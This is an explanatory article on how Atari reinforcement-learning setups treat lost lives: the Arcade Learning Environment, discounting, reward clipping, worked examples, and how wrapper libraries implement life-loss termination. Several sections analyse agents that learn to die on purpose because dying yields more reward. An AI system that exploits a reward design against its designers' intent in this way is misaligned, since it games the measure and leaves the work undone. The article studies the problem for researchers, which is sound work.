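# Life-loss signals and deliberate deaths in Atari reinforcement learning

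## Lives, episodes and scores in Atari games

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Many researchers test their agents on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Most of these games give the player several lives, so whoever trains an agent has to decide whether a training episode ends when the agent loses one life or only when the whole game is over. This choice affects what the agent learns. Under some settings, it learns to die deliberately. In Road Runner, for example, dying can let the agent replay an easy level and collect its points again. "Deliberately" here means only that the agent learned to die because dying led to more reward, and doesn't imply intention or awareness.

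### From screen to reward

Most of this work uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* as a common test for general-purpose agents. The ALE is built on Stella, an open-source program that imitates the console's hardware and runs the original game code. In every game, the agent receives the current screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and chooses one of 18 actions, which combine nine joystick positions with the fire button either down or up. Stella then moves the game forward, and the ALE returns the new screen and a reward. In most games the reward is the change in the score, so a shot that adds 30 points gives a reward of 30, and a step that leaves the score unchanged gives 0.

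The console draws 60 frames a second, but few agents choose a new action for each frame. With frame skipping, the software repeats each chosen action for a fixed number of frames, which speeds up play and makes the learning problem easier. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gives four and five as the common values. At a skip of four, the agent makes 15 decisions per second of game time. The Farama Foundation's documentation page *Environments* lists four as the default in the ALE's current environments.

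The ALE also reports when the game has ended. Bellemare and colleagues define an episode as beginning on the first frame after a reset command and ending when the game ends. The emulator then pauses until the next reset command because, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, some games would otherwise restart on their own after a number of frames, or when a button is pressed.

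A few games might never end. In Tennis an agent can simply never serve, so the ALE can cut an episode off after a set number of frames. Bellemare and colleagues set the limit at 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play. Their results already showed that a score may have little to do with playing a game as its designers intended. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, a policy of doing nothing beat every learning agent they tried, because an agent that doesn't play loses no points.

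### Return, discounting and clipped rewards

Researchers model this loop as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a reward. The game then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which gives each action a probability in each state. A single screen does not show everything about the state, such as which way a ball is flying, so agents commonly receive the last few screens stacked together.

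The agent learns to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards from a given step on. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. A common value for γ is 0.99; Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine*, present a research framework for Atari agents that has it as the default.

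Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 collects a reward of 1 on the first, 51st and 101st steps from now. The first reward has a weight of 1, the second 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and the third 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the return is about 1.97 although the score goes up by 3. A reward's weight halves with every 69 steps of delay, which is less than five seconds of play at 15 decisions a second. A reward one minute away, or 900 steps, has a weight of about 0.0001.

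An agent with this discount factor will therefore take 2 points now over 4 points a hundred steps later, because it values the later 4 points at only about 1.46. But the score is the undiscounted sum of the rewards in an episode, so by that measure the agent should have waited. Machado and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but defend it because agents generally score better when they train on the discounted return.

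Many agents also clip rewards before learning from them, keeping only the sign, so that any gain becomes 1 and any loss becomes −1. Scores differ enormously in size from one game to the next, and reward clipping makes it easier to find one group of training settings that works across all the games. However, the learner can no longer distinguish a large reward from a small one. In the rule booklet for Parker Brothers' *Montezuma's Revenge* (1984), a key is worth 50 points and a jewel 1,000. Twenty keys therefore add as much to the score as one jewel, but after clipping they give twenty times the reward.

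### Lives and game over

The player loses a life with each failure, and the game ends when no lives are left. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) gives dropping the ball in Breakout and running into a shark in Seaquest as examples.

In Breakout the player moves a paddle to keep a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks and scores by destroying them. The player has five lives, according to the Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page. When the ball gets past the paddle, the player loses a life and serves again. Roderick and colleagues point out that bricks broken in one life are still missing in the next, so losing a life doesn't let the player score from the same bricks again. In a game that sends the player back to the start of a level, the points in that level may become available again.

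After a lost life, Breakout does not continue until the player presses fire. The Farama Foundation warns that until then the screen does not change, no reward comes and the episode does not terminate, so an agent that has not learned to press fire can get stuck indefinitely. Donkey Kong needs the press only once, at the start of the game.

Montezuma's Revenge has a more complicated system of lives. The player guides an explorer, Panama Joe, through a maze of chambers and loses him to skulls, snakes, fire pits, laser gates or a long fall. Under Parker Brothers' rules for the editions on Atari's later 5200 console, home computers and the ColecoVision, the player starts with six Joes, one on the screen and five shown as hats in a corner. Castro and colleagues credit the agent with five lives, perhaps leaving out the one in play. The player can also gain lives. The rules allow for more than six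 Joes, and Pixelated Arcade's *Montezuma's Revenge*, an entry in a database of old games, lists an extra life at 10,000 points. A program that detects deaths therefore has to look for a fall in the number of lives, since a change could also be a gain.

On the easiest level of the Parker Brothers home editions, a player who has lost the last Joe can press fire to continue from the same spot with six new Joes and a score of zero. An agent in the ALE can't continue this way, because a reset returns the game to its initial configuration.

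The first version of the ALE gave agents the score and an end-of-game signal, but not the number of lives left. Version 0.5.0 added a function, lives(), that returns this number, according to the Farama Foundation's FAQ. The current Python interface includes it in the extra information returned with the screen and reward at every step. Not every older interface provided it. Roderick and colleagues, who ran the ALE from Java, had to modify the ALE to get the number.

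### Where the life-loss convention comes from

The practice of ending training episodes when the agent loses a life goes back to the deep Q-network (DQN), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2015. DQN was the first algorithm to reach human-level play in a large fraction of the Atari games, and many later agents built on its design.

DQN is a neural network that takes in the last four screens the agent saw and estimates, for each action, the return the agent will collect if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally a random one to explore. It stores each step in a memory as the state, the action, the reward, the next state, and whether the next state is terminal. Training draws random batches from this memory and adjusts the network to fit them.

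The terminal flag is a yes-or-no mark meaning that no further reward follows, so the learner counts only the immediate reward on a step that carries it. Mnih and colleagues set the flag in training whenever the agent lost a life. Castro and colleagues describe this as adding artificial episode boundaries to the replay memory, since the game has not ended. In the evaluation runs that produced the published scores, an episode lasted the whole game.

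The life-loss flag is appealing because it makes the loss from a death immediate. Nearly all Atari games give only positive points, so a death doesn't lower the score. It removes the chance to score later, perhaps minutes later, and a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks that loss to almost nothing. Machado and colleagues acknowledge that an agent whose episodes end only at game over often has difficulty learning what a lost life means.

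Under game-over termination, the terminal flag appears only when the whole game ends, while under life-loss termination it appears in training at every lost life. A life-loss signal is any information about a lost life that reaches the learner. Life-loss termination is one kind, and a penalty, meaning a negative reward at each death, is another.

Setting the end-of-episode flag need not reset the game. The documentation of garage, a toolkit for reinforcement learning, describes a wrapper (a layer of code between game and agent) that ends the episode when the agent loses a life but resets the game only when all lives are gone. If an agent scores 40, 60, 20, 90 and 30 points in its five lives of Breakout, the learner trains on five episodes, none worth more than 90 points, while the score table shows one game worth 240. Each episode after the first starts with the wall as the previous life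 left it rather than a full wall.

Published scores are for full games. Roderick and colleagues, who rebuilt DQN and followed its test procedure, averaged the trained agent's scores over 30 games. Readers can't tell from such averages whether training episodes ended at each lost life or only at the end of the game, so they have to look for that setting in the description of the method, if the researchers reported it.

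Bellemare and colleagues ended episodes only at game over in the first ALE benchmarks, and some groups kept that convention. Others followed DQN and ended training episodes at each lost life. Castro and colleagues list C51, Rainbow and IQN, three of DQN's best-known successors, as agents whose published versions trained with life-loss termination, though their own framework ends episodes only at game over by default. Machado and colleagues found both conventions still common and recommended using only game over.

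Researchers setting up a training run have to decide whether the learner gets a terminal flag, a penalty, or no signal until the game is over when it loses a life. Anyone interpreting the resulting score then has to judge whether the points came from playing the game well or from behavior that this choice encouraged, such as a well-timed death.

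## Choosing when a training episode ends, and what that makes a death worth

The terminal flag changes a single term in the formula that a learner uses to correct its estimates. Let Q(s, a) be DQN's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s. For every step in a training batch, the code works out a target y and moves Q(s, a) towards it. If the step paid a reward r and led to a new state s′, the target is

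y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where max picks the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in s′. The learner doesn't wait to see what the agent collects after s′. It uses its own estimate instead, which researchers call bootstrapping. With the terminal flag, the target is only

y = r

Programmers usually write both cases as one line, y = r + γ(1 − d) max Q(s′, a′), where d is 1 on a terminal step and 0 on any other. Some reverse the indicator, as in *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of simulated walking, where it is 0 on terminal steps and 1 on all others.

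An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a highest estimated value of 5 for the next state. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95 without the terminal flag and 1 with it. If the network's current estimate is 4.2, the update raises the estimate without the flag and lowers it with the flag, even though the action and reward are the same.

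*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface between agents and environments, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. After termination, the value is 0, as if the agent had entered a state that it can never leave and that gives no reward. Truncation means that a time limit stopped the episode. The agent could have kept collecting rewards, so the learner still bootstraps from the final state. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the same rule for time limits. Losing a life with four left fits neither description because the game continues, but life-loss termination treats it as termination. If the software marked it as truncation, the learner would bootstrap across the death and receive no signal about it.

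The low target first affects only the fatal action. One step earlier, the target depends on the best action in the next state, so a death that the agent can still avoid doesn't lower the estimate there. The low value spreads further back only from positions where every action leads to death. Roderick and colleagues show this in Breakout with a network trained under life-loss termination. The network's estimates for the different actions are nearly equal while the ball is far from the paddle, but much further apart when only a move to the left can save the ball.

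### What a death is worth under four signals

Suppose an agent with lives left can take one action that kills it or another that keeps it alive, and neither step scores points. Let S be the return from the next state if it survives, and D the return from the next state if it dies and continues with one life fewer. Surviving is worth γS. The table gives the value of dying, where N is the return from the start of a new game and p is the size of the penalty.

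| Signal in training | Dying with lives left is worth | Dying on the last life is worth | With lives left, dying beats surviving when |
|---|---|---|---|
| No terminal flag at all | γD | γN | D > S |
| Game-over termination | γD | 0 | D > S |
| Life-loss termination | 0 | 0 | S < 0 |
| Penalty per death, with the flag only at game over | γD − p | −p | γ(D − S) > p |

S and D include the signal's effects later in the game. Under life-loss termination, S counts rewards only up to the next death, because that death is also flagged as terminal. With a life-loss penalty, both S and D include the penalties for later deaths.

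Ending episodes only at game over differs from using no end-of-episode flag only when the agent loses its last life. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) removed the flag to measure what an agent learns from curiosity without help from a death signal. Without the flag, a death is an ordinary step from one state to another. The same group pointed out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that if the agent also trains on the game's score, this setting can reward the agent for restarting the game endlessly.

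The life-loss row holds whether the game continues after the death or restarts, since the target on the fatal step is r in both cases. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024), a paper on training agents on a desktop PC, calls the version without a restart "life information". Restarting does change which states the agent sees next. If every lost life restarts the game, the agent must replay the first level to reach the second, so it gets less practice in later levels.

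### A worked example with two levels

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent with k = 5 lives is at the end of Level 1. If it dies there, it goes back some way and earns a = 3,000 points by replaying the segment up to the same point. If it goes on, it earns b = 1,000 points in Level 2 before it dies, and each death there restarts the level. For now, rewards are not discounted.

Going on immediately earns kb = 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 points. Dying four times first earns (k − 1)a + b = 4 × 3,000 + 1,000 = 13,000 points. The agent can't gain from a fifth death at the end of Level 1, because the game would end without a replay.

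Each of the first four lives can buy either a replay or an attempt at Level 2, so dying pays as long as a is greater than b. The agent's skill in Level 2 determines b, and training can raise it:

| Points per life in Level 2 | Going on at once | Dying four times first |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| 3,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 4,000 | 20,000 | 16,000 |

Under game-over termination, the agent's return is the score of the whole game, so the best policy while b is 1,000 is to die four times. Under life-loss termination, dying at the end of Level 1 is worth 0 and going on is worth 1,000, so the agent goes on. This removes the incentive to die, but the agent scores 5,000 instead of 13,000. Its score stays lower until it earns 3,000 points per life in Level 2.

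The choice of when an episode ends also affects how quickly the agent gets the Level 2 practice that would make dying unprofitable. An agent that goes straight on plays all five lives in Level 2, while one that dies four times first plays only one there. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) describes the Road Runner agent's deliberate deaths as a local optimum, meaning a policy better than any similar one but not the best available, and notes that Level 2 takes a long time to master. In a short training run, life-loss termination could therefore give a lower score than game-over termination and still be better preparation for a longer run.

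### Penalties

Penalizing every death equally does not remove the agent's incentive to die on purpose in this example, because the agent loses all five lives either way. With a penalty of p points per death, playing on earns 5,000 − 5p and dying four times first earns 13,000 − 5p. The difference is 8,000 points for any p.

This argument assumes that the game ends only when the agent loses its last life. If a time limit can end it earlier, an agent with lives left has received fewer penalties, so the penalty does reward survival.

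A penalty p only on deaths in Level 1 works, because an agent that goes on to Level 2 never incurs it. Each deliberate death then gains a − p points and gives up b, so it stops being worthwhile once p exceeds a − b, or 2,000 points. The penalty can shrink as the agent gets better at Level 2 and b rises, and it is unnecessary once b reaches 3,000.

Saunders and colleagues used a much larger penalty for deaths in Level 1 of Road Runner. It was 15,000 more than the highest total reward their agents had reached in an episode, so that no later gain could make up for a death. Such a penalty requires game-specific information, namely the level in which the agent died and an upper limit on its return.

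Reward clipping can make the penalty too small to deter deliberate deaths. Suppose all points in the example come in awards of 100. After clipping, the replayed segment is worth 30 and a life in Level 2 is worth 10, so the penalty would have to exceed 20. If the training code clips the penalty along with the other rewards, the penalty can't exceed 1. Saunders and colleagues ran into this limit in Space Invaders, where they trained with clipped rewards and couldn't make the penalty larger than the agent's possible return.

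A learner can also get information about deaths without a terminal flag at each one. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) labelled each lost life in Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway as a catastrophe but treated only the final death as terminal.

Another option is to reduce the bootstrap term at a death instead of removing it. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this kind of reduction in simulated control tasks. It multiplies the discount factor by a number α between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the agent violates a constraint more severely, and the simulation continues without a reset. The same idea carries over to lost lives, although the researchers did not test it on Atari games. Setting α to 1 at each death gives game-over termination, and setting it to 0 gives life-loss termination. In the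 two-level example, a deliberate death is worthwhile only if αa is greater than b. While b is 1,000, any α below one third therefore removes the incentive, and a nonzero α still lets the learner count some of the reward that follows a death.

### Discounting and the last life

Discounting changes these sums because it makes the timing of rewards matter. Suppose replaying the segment and playing one life in Level 2 each take 100 steps, and the points arrive at the end. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of q = 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366.

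Going on is now worth 1,000 × (q + q² + q³ + q⁴ + q⁵), or about 574. Dying four times first is worth 3,000 × (q + q² + q³ + q⁴) + 1,000 × q⁵, or about 1,708. Dying deliberately is still worth more, and the condition is still that a is greater than b.

Discounting makes the number of lives much less important. An agent's return at the start of Level 2 is 574 with five lives and 567 with four. A careless death there therefore lowers the return by only about 1 per cent, although the agent loses 1,000 points of score. Under life-loss termination, the same death lowers the return from 366 to 0. This is the strongest argument for the convention, and *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) mentions it too.

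A higher discount factor also makes lives matter more. In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) trained with γ = 0.999, which they describe as extending the agent's planning horizon from 100 steps to 1,000. With that discount factor, the fifth life in the example would be worth about 606 out of a return of 3,741. The agent would still die deliberately, because dying four times first would be worth about 10,000.

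With discounting, an equal penalty on every death no longer cancels. An agent that dies at the end of Level 1 pays the penalty immediately, while an agent that goes on pays it 100 steps later, when it weighs less. Going on therefore saves p(1 − q) on each of the first four deaths and gives up q(a − b). The agent stops dying on purpose when

p(1 − q) > q(a − b)

At γ = 0.99 this requires a penalty of more than about 1,155 points, and at γ = 0.999 more than about 19,000. The required penalty grows as γ approaches 1 because the two agents' penalties come closer to cancelling. A penalty on Level 1 deaths alone only needs to exceed q(a − b), which is about 732 points at γ = 0.99 and 1,810 at γ = 0.999. An equal penalty on every death also gives the agent an incentive to postpone death, even if it earns no points in the meantime, because discounting shrinks a later penalty.

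Discounting can also favor deliberate deaths in training after they stop raising the score. Suppose the agent now scores 4,000 points per life in Level 2 but needs 200 steps to do so. Going on would score 20,000 in total, and dying four times first would score 16,000. With γ = 0.99, however, the discounted return is only about 619 for going on and about 1,711 for dying four times first, so an agent under game-over termination should keep dying. Reward clipping can have the same effect. If the 4,000 points come as eight awards of 500 and the replayed 3,000 as thirty awards of 100, and each award is clipped to 1, the undiscounted return is 40 for going on and 128 for dying four times first.

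On the last life in Level 1, the terminal flag at game over makes dying worth 0, while going on is worth 366 in the version with equal times, so the agent has no reason to die. Without any terminal flag, dying on the last life would be worth the discounted return from a new game, and the agent might have a reason to die a fifth time.

### Is it ever best to lose a life?

Roderick and colleagues defended life-loss termination by arguing that most people know a lost life is bad the first time they play, and that it is hard to imagine a situation where the optimal policy is to lose one. The two-level example is such a situation for an agent that plays Level 2 badly, because its best available plan is to lose four lives on purpose.

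Their remark may still be right about the best possible policy for a game. An agent that played Level 2 perfectly might score far more than 3,000 points per life and would then have no reason to go back. But in a game where even a perfect player can't score more in a later life than the replay gives, losing the life is optimal. A time limit can have the same effect near the end of an episode, when unused lives are about to become worthless and a death may give access to quick points. The assumption is therefore unsafe for some games, and least safe for an agent early in training.

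The flag removes the rewards after a death but leaves those the agent collects on the way to it. Roderick and colleagues also wrote that the flag essentially informs the agent that it should avoid losing a life "at all costs", which overstates its effect. Suppose that a fatal move gives one clipped reward, and that surviving gives three, after 150, 200 and 250 steps. With γ = 0.99, the three later rewards are worth about 0.44, so the agent takes the fatal move for a return of 1. Deliberate deaths therefore remain possible under life-loss termination even when all rewards are positive.

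In other situations the convention makes the agent too cautious. Pohlen and colleagues explain that an action ending the episode has a value of 0, which makes the agent averse to risk. They ended training episodes only at game over or after 50,000 steps, because their agent learned partly from recordings of an expert who kept playing after losing a life. The random network distillation paper has a similar argument about game over. A human player who fails at a risky move towards a secret room loses only the time it takes to play back to that point, while an episodic agent loses its entire future return.

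With several lives, this caution can lower the score. In another invented case, an agent can stay in a safe room and earn 1,200 points per life, or try a jump that kills it half the time. If the jump succeeds, the agent reaches a room worth 2,000 points per life, and later lives start there. Under life-loss termination, the jump is worth 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,000, so the agent stays and scores 6,000 with five lives. An agent that keeps trying the jump would average about 8,100, because after one success all its remaining lives start in the better room.

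In both invented cases, the learner ignores where the next life starts. Roderick and colleagues raised a related objection, that training with this convention is no longer Markovian, because the states where episodes start depend on the current policy. Strictly, though, each step of the game still depends only on the current state and action. The convention changes what the agent maximises, from the return of the whole game to the return of a single life.

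Their other objection was that the flag gives the agent strong extra information, which may not be available in settings such as robotics or more open-ended games. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) similarly argues that although the flag helps agents learn to avoid death, it is game-specific knowledge that a general benchmark should leave out. That objection would hold even if the flag improved every score.

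### When future rewards are negative

In the life-loss row of the table, the only condition for dying is S < 0. When the rest of a life will lose the agent points, a flagged death is attractive because it stops the losses. In their study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues described how strongly the effect of the end-of-episode signal depends on the sign of the reward. An agent that gets 1 for every step it stays alive and nothing at death learns to play for as long as possible, which is enough for a high score in Breakout and some other games. If the rewards are negative, the agent will try to end the episode as quickly as it can.

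Another invented case shows how this can lower a score. An agent with five lives has lost 10 points getting from the start of a level to a hazard. Crossing the rest of the level loses another 30 points and ends the game. If the agent dies at the hazard, it goes back to the start and loses another 10 points returning to the hazard. Without discounting, the full-game score is −40 if the agent crosses on its first life and −50 if it dies at the hazard in all five.

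Under life-loss termination, dying at the hazard is worth 0 and crossing is worth −30, so the agent dies in every life and ends with −50. Under game-over termination, dying with five lives left leads to four more approaches, which lose 40 points in total. Crossing loses only 30, so the agent crosses and ends with −40. With three lives left, however, dying until the game is over would lose 20 points and crossing 30, so the agent would still choose to die. Game-over termination therefore weakens this incentive without always removing it, because the end of the game also stops the losses.

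The game's own score seldom gives an agent a reason to die, because nearly all Atari games give only positive points. The problem is more likely when researchers add negative rewards, such as a small penalty for every step to make the agent hurry. If losing a life also ends the episode, an agent that hasn't yet found enough points to offset the penalty can do best by dying immediately.

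## What the software does when a life is lost

A wrapper, rather than the learning code, usually handles lives. It reads the number of lives, sets the terminal flag and controls what the agent plays next. Several libraries use a version of EpisodicLifeEnv, a short wrapper from OpenAI Baselines, OpenAI's reference implementations of reinforcement learning algorithms. There is a copy on Hugging Face, and Ray RLlib, a library for large training runs, has the same class in its *atari wrappers*. In the comments there, the programmers explain that they end episodes at a lost life to get better value estimates.

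### EpisodicLifeEnv line by line

EpisodicLifeEnv wraps the game and has the same two functions. step() plays one action and returns the new screen, the reward, a flag named done and some extra information. reset() begins an episode and returns its first screen. A training loop calls step() until done is true, then calls reset().

The wrapper keeps two variables. `lives` holds the number of lives after the latest step and starts at 0. `was_real_done` records whether the game itself has ended, and it starts as true so that the first reset() begins a real game. Each call to step() then goes through these lines in order:

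1. Pass the action to the game and receive the screen, the reward, done and the extra information.
2. Copy done into `was_real_done`.
3. Read the current number of lives from the ALE.
4. If that number is below `lives` but above 0, set done to true.
5. Store the current number in `lives` and return the results.

The wrapper copies `done` into `was_real_done` before it checks the lives, so `was_real_done` keeps the game's original flag. After a death with lives left, `done` is true and `was_real_done` is false. `reset()` later uses only `was_real_done` to tell a lost life from the end of the game.

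The wrapper stores the number of lives at every step, not only after a loss, so that it can detect the loss of a bonus life. Suppose an agent has three lives, wins a fourth and then loses it. The stored number rises from 3 to 4, so the drop back to 3 sets the flag. If the wrapper updated the number only after a loss, it would compare 3 with 3 and miss the death.

The number must be above 0 because of Q\*bert, where, according to the code comment, the counter sometimes stays at 0 for a few frames before the emulator reports that the game is over. Without this condition, the wrapper would set done as soon as the counter reached 0, while `was_real_done` was still false. The next reset() would then continue a game that was about to end, and the learner would receive an extra episode of perhaps a single step. With the condition, the last death produces one flag when the emulator reports game over,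 which in Q\*bert can be slightly after the death.

reset() first looks at `was_real_done`. If it is true, the wrapper restarts the game. If it is false, the wrapper plays one no-op, the action that does nothing, and returns the screen that follows. The function has to return a first screen for the new episode, and the no-op moves the game on from the moment of death to get one. The programmers' stated reason for not restarting is that the agent can then still reach every state of the game. The learning code doesn't have to change either, since it calls reset() as it would for any other episode.

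The Baselines version ignores the reward and the done flag from this no-op, so if the game ends during it, the training loop keeps sending actions to a finished game. Stable-Baselines3, a library of ready-made algorithms, checks for game over after the no-op and restarts the game if necessary (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*).

Ray RLlib's version treats only termination, not truncation, as a real end of the game. If a time limit inside the wrapper stops the game, the next reset() plays a no-op in the old game instead of starting a new one. Stable-Baselines3 treats both as real ends.

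### What the neighbouring wrappers add

EpisodicLifeEnv is one of several layers, and their order affects what happens after a death. In Baselines and Stable-Baselines3, the innermost layers play a random number of no-ops, up to 30, at the start of a game and repeat each action for four frames. EpisodicLifeEnv comes next, and the layers outside it press fire, shrink the image and clip the rewards.

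The random no-ops therefore happen only when a real game begins. A second or third life starts after the single no-op in reset(), which lasts four frames because it passes through the frame-skipping layer. The wrapper checks the number of lives only after all four frames of a step, so points from the frames just after a death still count towards the step in which the life was lost.

The fire layer is outside EpisodicLifeEnv, so it acts after every lost life. It presses fire and then plays one more action before the agent gets control. In Breakout, the agent therefore never has to learn to serve the ball. At each reset(), Baselines' frame-stacking layer also replaces the whole stack with four copies of the new screen, which removes any frames from before the death.

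### Flag and continue, or flag and restart

EpisodicLifeEnv flags the lost life and continues the same game. Other wrappers, such as Gymnasium's AtariPreprocessing, flag it and restart the whole game. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing*, the option `terminal_on_life_loss` sets the terminal flag whenever the number of lives falls, and reset() always restarts the game. The code checks the lives after every frame and ends the step early at a death. It has no special rule for a count of 0 and needs none, because a restart is correct there anyway.

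Suppose an agent has three lives in a game and loses them on steps 100, 180 and 240, scoring 5, 8 and 3 points in each life respectively. The table compares this game under EpisodicLifeEnv with a flag-and-restart run in which the agent dies on the same steps.

| Moment | Flag and continue | Flag and restart |
|---|---|---|
| Start | New game, 3 lives | New game, 3 lives |
| Step 100 | Flag set, 2 lives left; reset() plays a no-op; the next episode starts where the agent died or where the game puts it back | Flag set, 2 lives left; reset() starts a new game with 3 lives |
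| Step 180 | Flag set, 1 life left; reset() plays a no-op; the same game continues | Flag set, 2 lives left; reset() starts a new game with 3 lives |
| Step 240 | Flag set by game over; reset() starts a new game | Flag set, 2 lives left; reset() starts a new game with 3 lives |
| Learner's data | 3 episodes: the first, second and third lives of one game | 3 episodes: the first lives of three games |

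Both learners get three terminal flags in 240 steps, but the two designs differ in how often they restart the game. The first run restarts it once and the second restarts it three times. Under game-over termination, the first game would give one flag, on step 240, and one episode worth 16 points.

Under flag-and-restart, the agent always plays with three lives and never practises what comes after a death. If researchers then test it on full games, it spends two of its three lives in situations missing from its training data, such as a half-cleared level. Flag-and-continue trains the agent in those situations, so it suits a benchmark that scores full games, while flag-and-restart makes more sense when a single life is the whole task. *Atari wrapper with multi-processing*, a tutorial implementation, uses flag-and-restart and resets a five-life game after every life.

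*Beyond The Rainbow* uses separate names for the two designs. "Life information" only stores a terminal flag in the replay memory, while "terminal on loss of life" also resets the episode. The paper's table of settings lists them separately, and both are off in the main experiments. In the paper, Clark and colleagues also argue that results with life information are not comparable with results without it.

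The game continues with both EpisodicLifeEnv and life information, but the two differ slightly. EpisodicLifeEnv ends the episode for the training loop, which triggers a reset with a no-op, a press of fire and a new frame stack. With life information there is no reset, so in Breakout the agent has to serve the next ball itself.

### Options and defaults

Other software doesn't use these names consistently. `terminal_on_life_loss` means flag-and-continue in Stable-Baselines3 and flag-and-restart in Gymnasium. `episodic_life` is also inconsistent. EnvPool runs many games in parallel, and its documentation page, *Atari*, describes `episodic_life` as ending the episode at a lost life but resetting only at game over. The ALE now has its own software for parallel games, which the Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* describes. Its `episodic_life` option ends the episode when the agent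 loses a life, while `life_loss_info` gives the termination signal without a reset until all lives are gone. The contrast implies that the ALE's `episodic_life` restarts the game when a life is lost.

| Software | Option | Default | Effect of a lost life when the option is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Baselines | `episode_life` | On | Flag, same game continues |
| Stable-Baselines3 | `terminal_on_life_loss` | On | Flag, same game continues |
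| Ray RLlib | None; its Atari set-up functions always add the wrapper | On | Flag, same game continues |
| Gymnasium's AtariPreprocessing | `terminal_on_life_loss` | Off | Flag, game restarts |
| EnvPool | `episodic_life` | Off | Flag, same game continues |
| EnvPool | `zero_discount_on_life_loss` | Off | Discount of 0, same game continues |
| ALE vector environment | `episodic_life` | Off | Flag, game apparently restarts |
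| ALE vector environment | `life_loss_info` | Off | Flag, same game continues |
| Dopamine | Life-loss termination | Off | Artificial episode boundary in the replay memory |

The entry for Dopamine comes from the 2018 paper by Castro and colleagues. The defaults depend roughly on a library's origin. Baselines and the libraries that copied its class turn the flag on, while the ALE's maintainers keep it off. The Farama Foundation strongly encourages researchers not to end episodes at a lost life, and asks those who do to report it clearly. Someone who moves an experiment from Stable-Baselines3 to Gymnasium and keeps the defaults will therefore switch from ending episodes at a lost life to ending them at game over.

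Libraries that treat a lost life differently also differ in other defaults. *Atari of Dopamine*, theovincent's notes on replicating the Dopamine framework, lists a 0.25 probability that the game repeats the previous action instead of taking the one the agent chose, a setting known as sticky actions. Stable-Baselines3 and EnvPool turn sticky actions off by default. A comparison between two libraries may therefore vary both settings at once, in which case nobody can attribute the difference in scores to the treatment of lives.

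EnvPool's `zero_discount_on_life_loss` option works only through dm_env, a DeepMind interface that gives each step its own discount factor. A discount of 0 acts as a terminal flag without ending the episode. The gym interface has no discount field, and according to EnvPool the option has no effect there. A user who turns it on through gym and leaves EnvPool's other option, `episodic_life`, off therefore trains with no life-loss signal before game over.

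A particular version may also behave differently from its documentation. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* for version 0.11.1, from May 2025, list a fix that makes the vector environment end an episode when `episodic_life` is on. Runs with that option in version 0.11.0 may therefore have had no flag when a life was lost, even though their configuration files show one. In April 2024 a user of EnvPool reported that Breakout did not reset with episodic life on. Playing one game with a scripted agent and printing the lives, flags and restarts takes a few minutes and would catch either problem.

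### Start states that depend on the last life

When the same game continues after a lost life, each new episode starts where the last life ended. Roderick and colleagues objected to this because it makes the start states depend on the policy. The effect can be large in Breakout.

Suppose a wall has 100 bricks. An early agent that breaks 5 bricks per life starts its five lives with 100, 95, 90, 85 and 80 bricks, while a better agent that breaks 20 per life starts them with 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. The better agent spends much more of its training on thin walls, where the ball travels further between hits and points come more slowly. Its score on the fifth life is a poor measure of its skill unless the reader also knows how many bricks remained.

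This may not hurt learning, because full games contain the same thin walls and the agent practises the situations that count towards its score. But two agents with the same settings can train on quite different start states, and a curve of points per life reflects both skill and the difficulty of the starting position. Flag-and-restart avoids this because every episode starts from the opening of the game, apart from the random no-ops.

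### Scores per life instead of per game

Most training code uses a recorder, another wrapper that adds up rewards and logs the total when an episode ends. If the recorder is outside EpisodicLifeEnv, it receives a done flag after every life and logs each life as a separate game. In the three-life example, it would log 5, 8 and 3 points, an average of about 5.3, although the game's score was 16. Gymnasium's recorder, RecordEpisodeStatistics, logs its totals at the end of each episode (Farama Foundation, *Misc Wrappers*), so the figures a researcher gets depend on where it is placed.

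Ray RLlib's older set-up function avoids the error by putting its recorder innermost. The recorder saves a total only when its own reset() runs, and EpisodicLifeEnv calls that reset() only after a real game over. The recorder also adds up the game's original points, because any clipping happens further out, and measures length in frames, because the frame-skipping layer is outside it too. Ray RLlib's newer set-up function has no such recorder but still ends an episode at each lost life, so code that adds up rewards outside it gets totals per life.

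If a log records scores per life, covers only complete games, and every game has exactly five lives, the average score per game is five times the average score per life, apart from any points scored during steps that the wrappers play themselves. This doesn't work with bonus lives, because the number of lives then varies between games. The best and median game scores can be recovered only if the log also shows which lives belong to the same game.

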